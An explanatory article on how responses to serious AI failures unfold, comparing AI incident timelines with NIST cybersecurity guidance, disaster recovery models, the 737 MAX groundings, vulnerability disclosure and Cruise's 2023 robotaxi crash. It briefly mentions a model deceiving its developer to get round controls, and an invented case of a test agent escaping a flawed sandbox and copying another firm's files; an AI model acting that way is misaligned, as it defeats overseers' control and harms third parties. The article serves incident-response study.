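# How responses to serious AI failures unfold: containment, disclosure and timing

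## The steps of a response and how their timing is measured

AI incident response is the work people do after an AI system has caused harm or exceeded the limits its operators set. They find out that something is wrong, stop it, trace the cause, tell the people affected and, usually, turn the system back on. The field is young and borrows most of its methods from computer security. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces US government guidance in that older field back to 1991. Developers, regulators and firms that buy AI would like to know in advance who will act first in a response, how soon, and when everyone else will hear about it. Predicting this requires fixed terms, because the same response can look fast or slow depending on when the measurement starts.

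### What counts as a serious failure, and who is involved

A serious AI failure is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system causes grave harm, or in which the system breaks through limits meant to prevent such harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the main official definitions and found that they differ on whether harm must already have happened. The EU's AI Act reserves the term "serious incident" for events that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially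 raises the risk of catastrophe. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also accepts near-misses, which are events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not.

The start time of a response depends on how a failure is defined. Someone who counts only realised harm will start timing when the harm starts, which may be days after the system began to misbehave.

A second distinction is between attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model, and incidents in which the use or malfunction of an AI system causes the harm. Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed it in *AI Incident Management*, at a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Ordinary security practice already covers much of the first group, but the second presents most of the difficulty and is of most interest here.

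Several parties take part in a response, and one organisation can hold more than one role. The developer builds the model (EU law says "provider"), the deployer is the organisation that puts it into use, and the user is the person who interacts with it. An outside evaluator tests a model it did not develop, and a regulator has legal power to demand information or action. The affected party is whoever suffers the harm, and is often not a user. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes two incidents from November 2024 involving Google's parent company, Alphabet. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the student was both user and affected party. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and the sites had no comparable exchange with the system to save and report.

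People can disagree about how to assign the roles. Allmendinger and colleagues note that, for one incident, the AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited its AI system as deployers. They preferred the EU's definitions, under which a person using an AI system privately is not a deployer.

Roles affect timing because each party sees a different part of the event. The developer has the system's logs, while the affected party may have only a strange bill or an unexplained login. Automated monitoring does not fully make up for this. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than monitors had reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. With AI agents, the affected party can be entirely separate from the work that caused the incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about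 the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga points out that the organisations that developers' test agents reached in 2026 were not training or evaluating any agent themselves. His firm has an interest in the subject, but his observation is simple and explains why an affected party may not know whom to call.

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the program behaves usefully. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off or replace it with an earlier version, which is called a rollback. If the developer has released the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), it cannot switch off or roll back the copies other people hold.

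An agent is a model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a command line or another online service. Agents often hold credentials, the passwords and keys that let a program into other systems. Stopping an agent can therefore mean revoking its credentials as well as shutting down the machine it runs on. Participants at the NIST workshop warned that isolating a single machine may not be enough, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. If the isolation is flawed, a test can cause an incident on someone else's systems.

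### The points on the timeline

Nine points are enough to describe most responses. The right-hand column of the table follows an invented case in which a company is testing an agent in a sandbox and a faulty network setting lets the agent reach the open internet.

| Point | Meaning | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The harmful or unauthorised behaviour begins | 1 March: the agent starts copying files from another firm's server |
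| First signal | The earliest alert, complaint or log entry that could have revealed the failure | 11 March: the other firm emails a complaint, which lands in a general inbox |
| Recognition | The responsible organisation understands that it has a serious incident | 29 March: a security engineer reads the email and checks the network traffic |
| Containment | Action stops the harm from continuing or spreading | 29 March, two hours later: the engineer shuts down the test and revokes the agent's credentials |
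| Attribution | Someone establishes which system, and whose, caused the harm | 31 March: logs identify the agent and the model behind it |
| Notification | The organisation tells an affected party or an authority directly | 1 April: the company phones the other firm |
| Public disclosure | An organisation first states publicly that the incident happened | 3 April: the company publishes a blog post |
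| Recovery | Service, training or access resumes, with or without new safeguards | 20 April: testing restarts |
| Review | The organisation examines the causes and its own response | 15 May: the company completes a report |

This company took 33 days to disclose the failure if we count from its onset, 23 days from the first signal, and five days from recognition. All three figures are correct, but a press officer and a plaintiff's lawyer would choose different ones.

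The choice of starting point can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a second company has a similar failure on the same day, recognises it on 2 March from its own alert and goes public on 14 March. Counted from recognition, it took 12 days, more than twice as long as the first company. Counted from onset, it took 13 days, while the first company took 33. A single figure for "time to disclosure" hides the fact that the second company recognised its failure sooner but then took longer to disclose it.

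So the intervals need to be kept separate. The time from onset to containment is how long the harm lasted, which was 28 days in the invented case. The time from first signal to recognition is how long the organisation had evidence it had not understood, which was 18 of those 28 days. The times from recognition to notification and from recognition to public disclosure show how long it knew before it notified anyone and before it told the public. Recognition is probably the hardest of these dates for an outsider to check, because it depends on what particular people inside the organisation understood and when.

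NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* suggests several measures of "time per incident" that do not share a starting point. They include the time from the beginning of the incident to its discovery and to each later stage, the time the team took to respond to the initial report, and the time it took to inform management and outside bodies. The guide also distinguishes a precursor, a sign that an incident may happen later, from an indicator, a sign that one may have happened or be happening now. The first signal in the table is the earliest indicator. Most attacks give the target no precursors, while indicators are so numerous (NIST mentions thousands or even millions of alerts a day) that the first signal is often obvious only to someone who already knows what to look for.

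The onset of an incident can also be hard to date. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes harms with no clear beginning, among them the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear whether to count that as one incident or one for every family, and each answer gives a different start date. Even for more ordinary incidents, the onset date is often missing. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents from three public databases to company filings, and could determine when the harm began for 1,036 of them. For the other 865, nearly half, they used the date under which the database listed the incident. Measuring time from onset in those cases would require further research. The better-documented failures usually used as case studies are therefore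 a selected group, and may well differ from the rest in how quickly people dealt with them.

### The cybersecurity cycle behind most AI plans

The 2012 guide, formally Special Publication 800-61 revision 2, divides incident response into four phases.

1. Preparation. The organisation sets up and trains a response team, gathers its tools and tries to keep the number of incidents down.
2. Detection and analysis. The team works out whether an incident has occurred and how far it extends, ranks it against other work, and informs those who need to know.
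3. Containment, eradication and recovery. The team stops the damage, removes the cause (malicious software, say, or a compromised account) and restores normal operation.
4. Post-incident activity. The team meets to draw lessons, ideally within several days of the end, and writes a report with a timestamped chronology. The lessons feed into preparation, which closes the circle.

The circle contains a smaller loop between the second and third phases. A team removing malicious software from one machine may find it on others and have to return to the second phase. Responders can therefore be sure of the date of containment only afterwards, because the first attempt may not have stopped the harm.

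Two details of the guide matter for AI cases. NIST placed notification in the second phase, before containment, though much of this notification was internal (to the chief information officer and the legal department, for example) and the outside recipients were mainly government responders and the police. It also advised handlers to focus on containment and recovery rather than on identifying the attacking machine, which it called potentially "time-consuming and futile". In the terms used above, it put containment before attribution. That order makes sense when the attacker is a stranger whom the victim cannot reach. It is less clearly right when the source is a developer's own agent, because attribution may then be the quickest way to get the agent shut down.

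In April 2025, NIST replaced the guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which explains that the circular model suited a time when incidents were relatively rare and narrow and teams usually finished within a day or two. Incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so an organisation that waits until an incident is over to learn from it will already be dealing with the next one.

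Revision 3 therefore replaces the phases with six functions that run continuously. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing risk management and correspond to the old preparation phase. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response itself. Organisations feed lessons from all six into an improvement process as soon as they learn them. The order of events changes little, since an organisation still has to detect an incident before it can respond to it. But Nelson and colleagues no longer treat a response as a separate episode with a clean end. They also leave organisations free to use whichever model suits them best.

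Plans for AI incidents have closely followed this family. The steps in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) begin with detection, verification and response, and align closely with the four phases of revision 2. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) has a section on alignment with revision 3. The voluntary practices that US agencies issued for AI agents in October 2026 also draw on revision 3, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

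Revision 3's definition of an incident, which comes from a federal statute, fits AI agents imperfectly. It covers an occurrence that jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority", or that violates or threatens to violate law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. The AI developer Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that this does not suit an agent that has authorisation and causes harm anyway, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The second half of the definition would presumably cover an agent that breaks its operator's rules. An agent that does damage while staying within its permissions is harder to classify, and a team that does not think it has an "incident" may never start timing its response.

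Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) worries that existing frameworks do not deal adequately with systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe, and that responders who cannot tell how far a problem extends may suspend far more than they need to. NIST plans to adapt its guidance, with one part on security incidents and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. In its workshop report, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST acknowledges that conventional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

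### Two claims: order and duration

The claim that responses to AI failures follow a pattern can mean that the steps come in a regular order or that they take a regular length of time. The order could be regular even if the timing varies widely. For example, every developer might contain a failure before disclosing it, but some might take an afternoon to do both and others half a year. A regulator who knows the usual order can tell what to ask for next, but needs to know the usual timing to tell when it is late.

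Some of the order is true by definition and so counts as evidence for nothing. Nobody can recognise a failure before it begins, or recover from it before containing it, given what the words mean. The informative pairs are those that could go either way:

- Containment and recognition. An automatic monitor can end a test before any person understands what it has caught.
- Containment and attribution. The 2012 guide puts containment first, for reasons that may not carry over to a developer's own agents.
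- Notification and public disclosure. The affected party may hear directly, or may read about it in the news along with everyone else.
- Recognition and public disclosure. Nelson and colleagues observe that the media sometimes learn of incidents from sources other than the organisation's own press staff, and an outsider could go public before the developer has understood anything.
- Recovery and review. A company may restart a system first and work out what went wrong later.

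People who design reporting rules disagree about how much analysis should come before a report to the authorities. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes response as happening in real time and reporting as a formal notice that follows within a set window. It warns against windows too short for thorough analysis. The Forum's members would have to meet these deadlines, which gives them an interest in longer ones, though the trade-off is real. Waiting for more analysis makes a report less likely to be wrong, but the report may then come too late to help someone whose systems are still exposed.

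Evidence from computer security suggests that the order of steps in a response is more stable than their duration. NIST's 2012 guide sorted incidents into four categories by how hard recovery would be, and recovery time was predictable in only two. In the third it was unpredictable, and in the fourth recovery was impossible, for instance because an attacker had already posted stolen data publicly. By the time of revision 3, the typical recovery had lengthened from a day or two to weeks or months, while detection, response and recovery stayed in the same order. This evidence is one agency's impression of one field, not a measured series.

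Measuring how long a response takes also requires a way to handle steps that never happened. Of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, the companies themselves reported fewer than 2% in their securities filings, though they may well have disclosed others elsewhere, such as in a blog post. If a company has not disclosed an incident anywhere, its time to disclosure has no value yet and can't be included in an average. Averaging only the companies that did disclose will make disclosure look faster and more regular than it is.

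## What disaster, aviation and cybersecurity timelines predict

Researchers have had decades to look for patterns in how people respond to floods, air crashes and software flaws, and some of their claims are precise enough to test. The boldest, from disaster research, is that each period of recovery lasts about ten times as long as the one before it. If something similar held for AI failures, a regulator who knew how long the first period had lasted could estimate when the rest would end.

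### The tenfold rule for disaster recovery

In 1977 J. Eugene Haas, Robert Kates and Martyn Bowden published *Reconstruction Following Disaster*, in which they called recovery "ordered, knowable, and predictable". Sobhaninia, Pijawka and Buckman (2021), in *Revisiting the Kates-Pijawka Model for Disaster Recovery in the Age Resiliency*, trace the model to a chapter in that book by Kates and Pijawka on the pace of reconstruction. It has four periods:

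1. Emergency. People search for survivors, shelter and feed the displaced, and clear the main roads.
2. Restoration. Crews repair whatever is repairable, such as power lines, and ordinary life partly resumes.
3. Replacement reconstruction. The city rebuilds the housing, infrastructure and jobs it lost.
4. Commemorative or betterment reconstruction. The city builds memorials and tries to improve on what stood there before.

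Restoration should take about ten times as long as the emergency, and replacement reconstruction about ten times as long as restoration. For a one-week emergency, *The Disaster Cycle*, lecture notes from California State University, Long Beach, gives 10 weeks for restoration, 100 for reconstruction and 200 to 1,000 for the commemorative period. That last range is too wide to be much of a prediction. Kates, Colten and colleagues (2007), in *Reconstruction of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina*, claim the tenfold ratio only for restoration and replacement reconstruction, which is more defensible.

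The rule is appealing because E is known early, but it multiplies any error in E. Misjudging the end of the emergency by one week changes the forecast length of reconstruction by 100 weeks, or nearly two years.

San Francisco's recovery from the earthquake and fire of 1906 fits the pattern well. The emergency lasted four weeks, restoration 40 weeks and replacement reconstruction nine years, against a predicted 400 weeks (7.7 years). But this fit is weak evidence, because researchers first worked out the four periods by studying San Francisco. Kates and colleagues also cite studies of earthquakes in Italy, Nicaragua and the United States, and of American floods, as showing roughly the same ratio.

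### The test in New Orleans

Hurricane Katrina reached New Orleans on 29 August 2005, and floodwater covered about 80% of the city. In an article published in October 2006, Kates and three co-authors compared the first year of recovery with the model.

They estimated that the emergency lasted six weeks, the time it took to drain the city. If each phase takes ten times as long as the one before, restoration should have taken 60 weeks. They counted 40, ending when engineers had nearly restored the levees, so restoration took 6.7 times as long as the emergency. They forecast that replacement reconstruction would take 8 to 11 years, roughly ten times 40 to 60 weeks.

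This was a lenient test, because the result depended heavily on the dates chosen for the end of each period. Kates and colleagues acknowledge that the emergency could also be said to have ended on 3 December 2005, when emergency sheltering stopped. It would then have lasted 14 weeks, and the rule would give 140 weeks of restoration and 1,400 weeks, or about 27 years, of reconstruction. The end of restoration is just as debatable. When the levees were nearly ready, most of the services with data, including electricity, schools and hospitals, were running at less than half their previous capacity, largely because many residents had not returned.

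They offer two explanations for the short restoration. The first is that the government put unusual amounts of money and effort into the levees. The second is that failures in the emergency response added two weeks to an emergency that should have lasted four, as San Francisco's did, in which case a 40-week restoration fits the rule exactly. The second explanation makes the rule fit by replacing the measured length of the emergency with San Francisco's. If both explanations are allowed, it is hard to see what length of restoration would have counted against the rule.

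The long forecast is no easier to score. The Long Beach notes, last revised in 2021, describe the direction of New Orleans's reconstruction as still contested 16 years after the storm. Kates and colleagues call the sequence and timing "somewhat controversial" and present them mainly as a calendar of past experience that a city can use to judge its progress. The evidence supports this more modest use better than it supports forecasting.

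### Overlapping phases and unequal recoveries

The sociologist David Neal studied the boundary between the response and recovery phases after a tornado hit Lancaster, Texas, on 25 April 1994, killing three people and destroying 258 homes. His team arrived within 36 hours and interviewed more than 20 people from the organisations involved, deliberately avoiding the words "response" and "recovery" in their questions. *Transition from Response to Recovery* (Neal, 1995) lists each activity and the days on which it took place.

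Most activity in the first two days after the tornado was emergency response. Over the next two to four days response and early recovery went on together, and by the fifth or sixth day recovery dominated. Neal found no single date when response gave way to recovery. Rubbish collection resumed within a day, while police were still staffing roadblocks after a week. Some activities belonged to both phases. Volunteers and prisoners clearing bricks from the town centre stacked them neatly against a wall so that builders could reuse them months later. Recovery could also cut the response short, as when a school stopped serving as a shelter because the superintendent wanted to restart classes.

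Neal developed the objection in a 1997 article. According to the summary in Focus on Floods' *Reconsidering the phases of disaster* (2014), he argued that phases overlap, recur and have several dimensions, so researchers should not treat them as discrete events in time. Haas, Kates and Bowden had conceded much of this, calling their own divisions "arbitrary" at best. The criticism has continued, and *Stop going around in circles* (2021) reports complaints that the "disaster cycle" diagram is too simple to be of much use.

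A single timeline also hides differences between groups. One year after the San Francisco earthquake, 74% of a sample of unskilled workers had disappeared from the area, compared with 40% of white-collar workers. After the 1992 earthquakes in Humboldt County, California, Eugenie Rovai found that the poor town of Rio Dell went through the stages much later than picturesque Ferndale. Rovai and Christine Rodrigue later found that after the Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles, neighbourhoods recovered more slowly if they had received too little press coverage for the damage they suffered. A few of these neighbourhoods were rich.

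Only the model's order of emphasis holds up. Emergency work peaks first, then repairs, then rebuilding, and each usually takes longer than the one before. According to California State University, Long Beach, critics have mostly accepted the sequence but objected to the tenfold ratio as "false precision". Lincoln Institute of Land Policy (2024) reports doubts about the sequence but finds value in the 1977 estimates that a city needs more than two years to regain its former level of capital and activity, and often ten or more to finish major reconstruction.

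Giving a single "recovery" date for an AI failure may therefore leave out others. A company might restore service for paying customers in a day while the people its system harmed are still trying to get an answer from the company.

### Turner's incubation period

The recovery model begins when disaster strikes. Barry Turner, a British sociologist, was more interested in the years before. He read the reports of public inquiries to find out what organisations had failed to notice, and published the results in a 1976 paper and a 1978 book, *Man-Made Disasters*. According to *Barry Turner*, a retrospective article on his work, he described the following sequence:

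1. Normal starting point. People hold accepted beliefs about hazards and take precautions to match.
2. Incubation period. Events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and nobody notices them or grasps what they mean.
3. Precipitating event. Something happens that reveals the gap in the defences.
4. Onset. The direct consequences of the failure follow immediately.
5. Rescue and salvage. People make rapid, improvised changes to what they believe and do.
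6. Full cultural readjustment. An inquiry reports, and the organisation or society revises its beliefs and rules. Lecture slides from a Brazilian university, UNESP's *A incubação dos desastres*, give this as the final stage.

One of the three disasters in the 1976 paper was at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal mine waste slid onto a school in October 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Three years earlier, a council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger the waste posed to the school.

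Turner gave four kinds of reasons why warnings like this go unheeded. People hold rigid beliefs, focus on a different, more visible problem, or dismiss complaints from outsiders. Information gets lost in a complicated situation. Precautions fall out of date, so nobody notices when staff break them. Finally, people are reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down emerging dangers.

Turner used "onset" for the start of the damage, whereas for AI failures it means the start of the misbehaviour that leads to the damage. Some of what he would call incubation can therefore come after the onset of an AI failure. In the invented case of the company testing an agent, an example is the 18 days a complaint sat in a general inbox. The neglected complaint came from an outsider, as at Aberfan.

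The model predicts that by the time an organisation recognises a serious failure, somebody will already have had a warning. It gives little indication of how long failures incubate, beyond Turner's remark that his three cases had been incubating "for a number of years".

Even the prediction about order is weaker than it looks. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had his own theory of accidents, objected that investigations examine only systems that failed and leave out similar systems that did not. Any large organisation has unread complaints at any given time, so investigators who search hard enough after a disaster will nearly always find one that fits. To show that warnings predict failures, investigators would need to know how often comparable warnings were not followed by a failure, and inquiry reports do not include that number.

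Perrow and Turner also differed over how long disasters take to develop. Turner thought large-scale disasters require "time, resources and organization". Perrow was more concerned with small failures that interact in unexpected ways, in systems so tightly coupled that operators cannot step in before serious damage occurs. Better reading of complaints would help with the failures Turner described, but much less if the first readable warning arrived almost at the same time as the harm.

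### Why one 737 MAX crash did not ground the fleet

The unheeded warning about the Boeing 737 MAX was itself a disaster. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had not described it in the pilots' manual. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design.

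| Date | Event | Days after first crash |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX suffers the fault, and its crew lands safely | −1 |
| 29 October 2018 | The same aircraft crashes off Indonesia as Flight 610, killing 189 people | 0 |
| 7 November 2018 | The FAA issues an emergency directive on how pilots should react | 9 |
| 10 November 2018 | Boeing tells airlines about MCAS by name | 12 |
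| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people | 132 |
| 11 March 2019 | China grounds the aircraft | 133 |
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds it in the United States | 135 |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA lifts its order, after changes to the software and to pilot training | 751 |
| 9 December 2020 | A Brazilian airline, Gol, resumes passenger flights | 772 |
| January 2023 | Passenger flights resume in China | over 1,500 |

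After the first crash, the FAA issued a directive and believed it had contained the danger, because pilots now knew to switch off the motor that was moving the tail. The flight on 28 October seemed to support this, since its crew had used the switches and landed, although a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit had helped them. The second crash undermined that belief because, according to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew of Flight 302 also used the switches but could not regain control.

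The first crash also seemed to have several causes. Indonesian investigators eventually listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, maintenance of the sensor and the crew's actions. A regulator that suspects one airline's maintenance has less reason to ground other airlines' aircraft.

But the FAA recognised a serious problem within weeks of the first crash, so ignorance explains only part of the delay. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have as many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, as a US House committee revealed a year later. Fifteen crashes over several decades is about one every few years, and Boeing was expected to have new software ready within months. The FAA in effect accepted the risk of a crash in the meantime, and the second crash came 132 days after the first.

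Regulators sometimes ground an aircraft before a second crash. In 1979 the FAA grounded the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 only 12 days after an engine tore off one in Chicago, once inspectors had found cracks in other DC-10s. In January 2013 it grounded the Boeing 787 nine days after a battery fire on a parked aircraft, following a second battery failure in Japan. Nobody had died in either incident. In both cases the FAA acted on physical evidence that other aircraft shared the defect. In March 2019 it waited to ground the 737 MAX until satellite tracking data and wreckage linked the two crashes. The Chinese regulator had grounded the plane two days earlier because the crashes were broadly similar.

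In aviation, full containment has tended to come only after someone connects the failure to the aircraft type. NIST's old advice to computer-security teams was nearly the opposite, to contain the incident first and leave attribution for later. An AI developer may similarly delay full containment if it treats each misbehaving agent as a local configuration error.

Groundings varied widely in length even under the same regulator. The DC-10 was grounded for 37 days, the 787 for a little over three months and the MAX for 616 days in the United States. These cases also show nothing like the tenfold rule. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, then took about 200 times as long to clear it. But the grounding came 135 days after the first crash, and clearing the aircraft took less than five times that long.

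### The 90-day limit in cybersecurity

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a procedure for handling software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Ideally nobody has exploited them yet, so most of these cases resemble near-misses more than incidents. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software. The company confirms the flaw, writes a patch to fix it and releases the patch with a public notice. The researcher then publishes the technical details. If the company misses an agreed deadline, the researcher publishes anyway.

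The customary deadline for public disclosure is 90 days after the private report, largely because of Project Zero, a team Google set up in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software. But the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated such disclosures for much longer, normally allows 45 days.

Disclosure deadlines are meant to stop companies from putting off fixes for flaws that attackers may already have found, but publishing a flaw before there is a patch alerts other attackers while users are still defenceless. In January 2015, Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, and Microsoft complained publicly. Google kept its 90-day deadline but soon added a 14-day grace period for companies with a patch on the way. Since 2021 it has also usually waited 30 days after a timely patch before publishing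 details, to give users time to install the patch.

According to Google's own figures, the deadline seems to work, at least for the companies Project Zero deals with. Companies fixed 93% of the 376 flaws the team reported between 2019 and 2021, and the average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021. These companies are mostly large and well staffed, and they know the team will publish, so smaller ones may well be slower.

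Kates and his colleagues were looking for a regularity in what cities did when they proposed the tenfold rule, whereas security researchers created the 90-day regularity by announcing what they would do. Such a deadline can be a good guide to when the public will hear about a flaw, as long as somebody outside the company has the information and is willing to publish it, but it is a poorer guide to how long the repair will take. Project Zero agreed to wait much longer for Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the design of processors from several manufacturers. It reported them on 1 June 2017, and they became public 216 days later, on 3 January 2018. This was six days before the agreed date, because outsiders had begun to work out what the secret patches were for.

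Attackers can still exploit a flaw after a patch is released. The makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, fixed a serious flaw in March 2017. The credit agency Equifax failed to install the patch, and attackers used the flaw to get into its systems in May.

Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline drops to seven days when attackers are already using a flaw. Most AI incidents are closer to the seven-day case, because the harm has already begun.

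### What has to hold for the comparison with AI

Each of these timelines depends on physical or institutional facts that an AI failure may lack.

| Condition | Timeline that relies on it | AI failure that meets it | AI failure that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable site | Disaster recovery | An agent damages one company's servers | A chatbot gives harmful advice to users in many countries |
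| A bounded fleet | Aircraft grounding | Only the developer runs the model | Anyone can download the model |
| An independent investigator | Air crash inquiries | An outside body can demand the logs | The developer investigates itself and chooses what to publish |
| A fix that can be distributed | Vulnerability disclosure | A network setting is wrong | The harmful tendency comes from training |

The site matters because it gives everyone the same starting point and a visible measure of progress. Kates and colleagues could argue over whether the emergency in New Orleans ended when the city was drained or when the shelters closed, but people could see both events. When a chatbot harms scattered users, the harm starts separately for each one, and there is no shared physical damage by which to measure recovery.

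A model that only its developer runs is easier to withdraw than an aircraft. In March 2019, 59 airlines had 387 Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in service, and grounding them all took a series of decisions by national regulators. A developer can withdraw its own model without anyone's permission, perhaps within minutes. But it also bears the cost of doing so, and often no outside authority can order a withdrawal as China's regulator ordered the MAX grounded. Nobody has a list of all the copies of an open-weight model, so there is no way to withdraw them all.

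Under the Chicago Convention, an international treaty, the country where an aircraft crashes investigates the accident. International standards call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. Indonesia met both targets for Flight 610. Ethiopia published its preliminary report on Flight 302 in under a month but did not publish the final one until December 2022, more than three and a half years after the crash. Even in this system, only the early findings are reliably prompt. No treaty gives an outside body a similar right to an AI developer's logs, so when the public learns the cause of an AI failure depends much more on the developer's decisions.

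The comparison with cybersecurity is probably weakest when it comes to fixes. A leaked password or a badly configured sandbox is an ordinary security flaw, and a 90-day disclosure limit suits it about as well as it suits any other. But if the harmful behaviour comes from the model's weights, there may be no single faulty line of code to correct. The developer can retrain the model, add a filter or roll back to an earlier version, but each of these may leave some of the behaviour in place or break something else, and testers may need a long time to find out. A researcher who publishes on day 90 could therefore give attackers a method that still works.

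## Cruise's robotaxi crash of October 2023

Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned, ran driverless taxis. On 2 October 2023 one of them hit a pedestrian whom another car had just knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath. The case meets three of the four conditions for a comparison with older industries: the crash had a site, the fleet was small and known, and new software could fix the fault. The fourth, an independent investigator, is more doubtful. The fullest account comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired to examine how Cruise had dealt with the authorities. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents,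 so readers can follow what Cruise knew almost hour by hour.

### The crash and the first night

At about 9:29 p.m., a human-driven Nissan hit a woman crossing against the light and threw her into the next lane. The Cruise car struck her about three seconds later. Exponent concluded that probably neither the Cruise car nor a reasonable human driver could have avoided her.

In Exponent's view, an attentive human driver would then have stayed put. The car's software had lost track of the woman and misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after the kind of side impact it had registered. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error prevented the software from detecting this. The car paused for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again, reaching 7.7 mph and dragging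 the woman about 20 feet.

The car stopped 8.8 seconds after hitting the pedestrian, because one wheel had turned at a different rate from the others and the software treated this as a fault. Otherwise it could have gone on for up to 100 feet. The immediate harm therefore ended more or less by luck, before anyone at Cruise had recognised the failure. The rest of the fleet kept driving with the same software.

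Some people had early signs of what had happened. Cruise's remote-assistance workers in Arizona connect to a car after a collision. According to notes from interviews Cruise held more than a week later, one of them had seen and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car pulling over. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos and noticed blood two to three car lengths from where the car stopped. None of this reached senior managers that night. A 45-second video showing the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until it had processed the rest of the car's data, more than four hours later.

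Meanwhile, managers were preoccupied with the press. Early news stories had left out the Nissan, and more than 140 people were invited to a 12:15 a.m. meeting about how to correct them. At 12:53 a.m. Cruise published a statement that described the Nissan's role but did not mention the dragging, which its writers did not yet know about.

Cruise staff recognized what had happened at 3:45 a.m., six and a quarter hours after the crash. The company's director of systems integrity, an engineer, wrote in an internal channel with 77 members that the car had moved another one or two car lengths after stopping. A colleague asked whether the woman had been underneath, and he replied that he believed so. Managers discussed the movement at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45 a.m., attended by a total of 109 people, not counting staff in five conference rooms.

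Cruise disclosed the crash nearly three hours before it recognised how serious its own part had been. By one measure, it took under three and a half hours to disclose the crash publicly. But it did not publicly acknowledge that its car had dragged a pedestrian until 24 October, more than 21 days after the crash.

### What officials and reporters learned

At the 6:45 meeting, senior leaders decided not to change the public statement. Well into the afternoon, press staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. They also showed reporters a video that ended before the car reached her.

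Cruise planned to be more open with officials. Its staff would play the full 45-second video and answer any questions about it, but would not bring up the dragging themselves.

| Audience | First briefing or statement, 3 October | What Cruise told or showed them | First clear account of the dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 12:53 a.m. | The Nissan's role, then a shortened video | 6 October, in Forbes |
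| Mayor's office | 10:05 a.m. | Full video, over a poor connection | An adviser saw the car move again but did not ask about dragging |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | 10:30 a.m. | Full video, which kept cutting out | 3 October, 1:40 p.m., when Cruise sent the file |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol | 11:30 a.m. | Disputed | From another agency; full video on 13 October |
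| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | About 12:30 p.m., by phone | Talking points that left out the dragging | 19 October, when Cruise sent the full video |
| City transport, police and fire officials | 3:30 p.m. | Full video, with no technical trouble | During the meeting |

The plan failed most clearly with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. In a preparatory meeting, a deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". On the call with NHTSA, the engineer played the video from his home computer, over a connection that kept failing. At one point he paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody on the call told NHTSA about the dragging.

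Cruise sent NHTSA the video that afternoon but left the dragging out of its first two written reports, although NHTSA requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise filed the one-day report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October. The ten-day report repeated its account and stated that there were no updates. The paralegal who prepared both said that he had not known about the dragging when he filed the first. Cruise included the dragging in the 30-day report, at the start of November, after GM had pressed for a fuller account.

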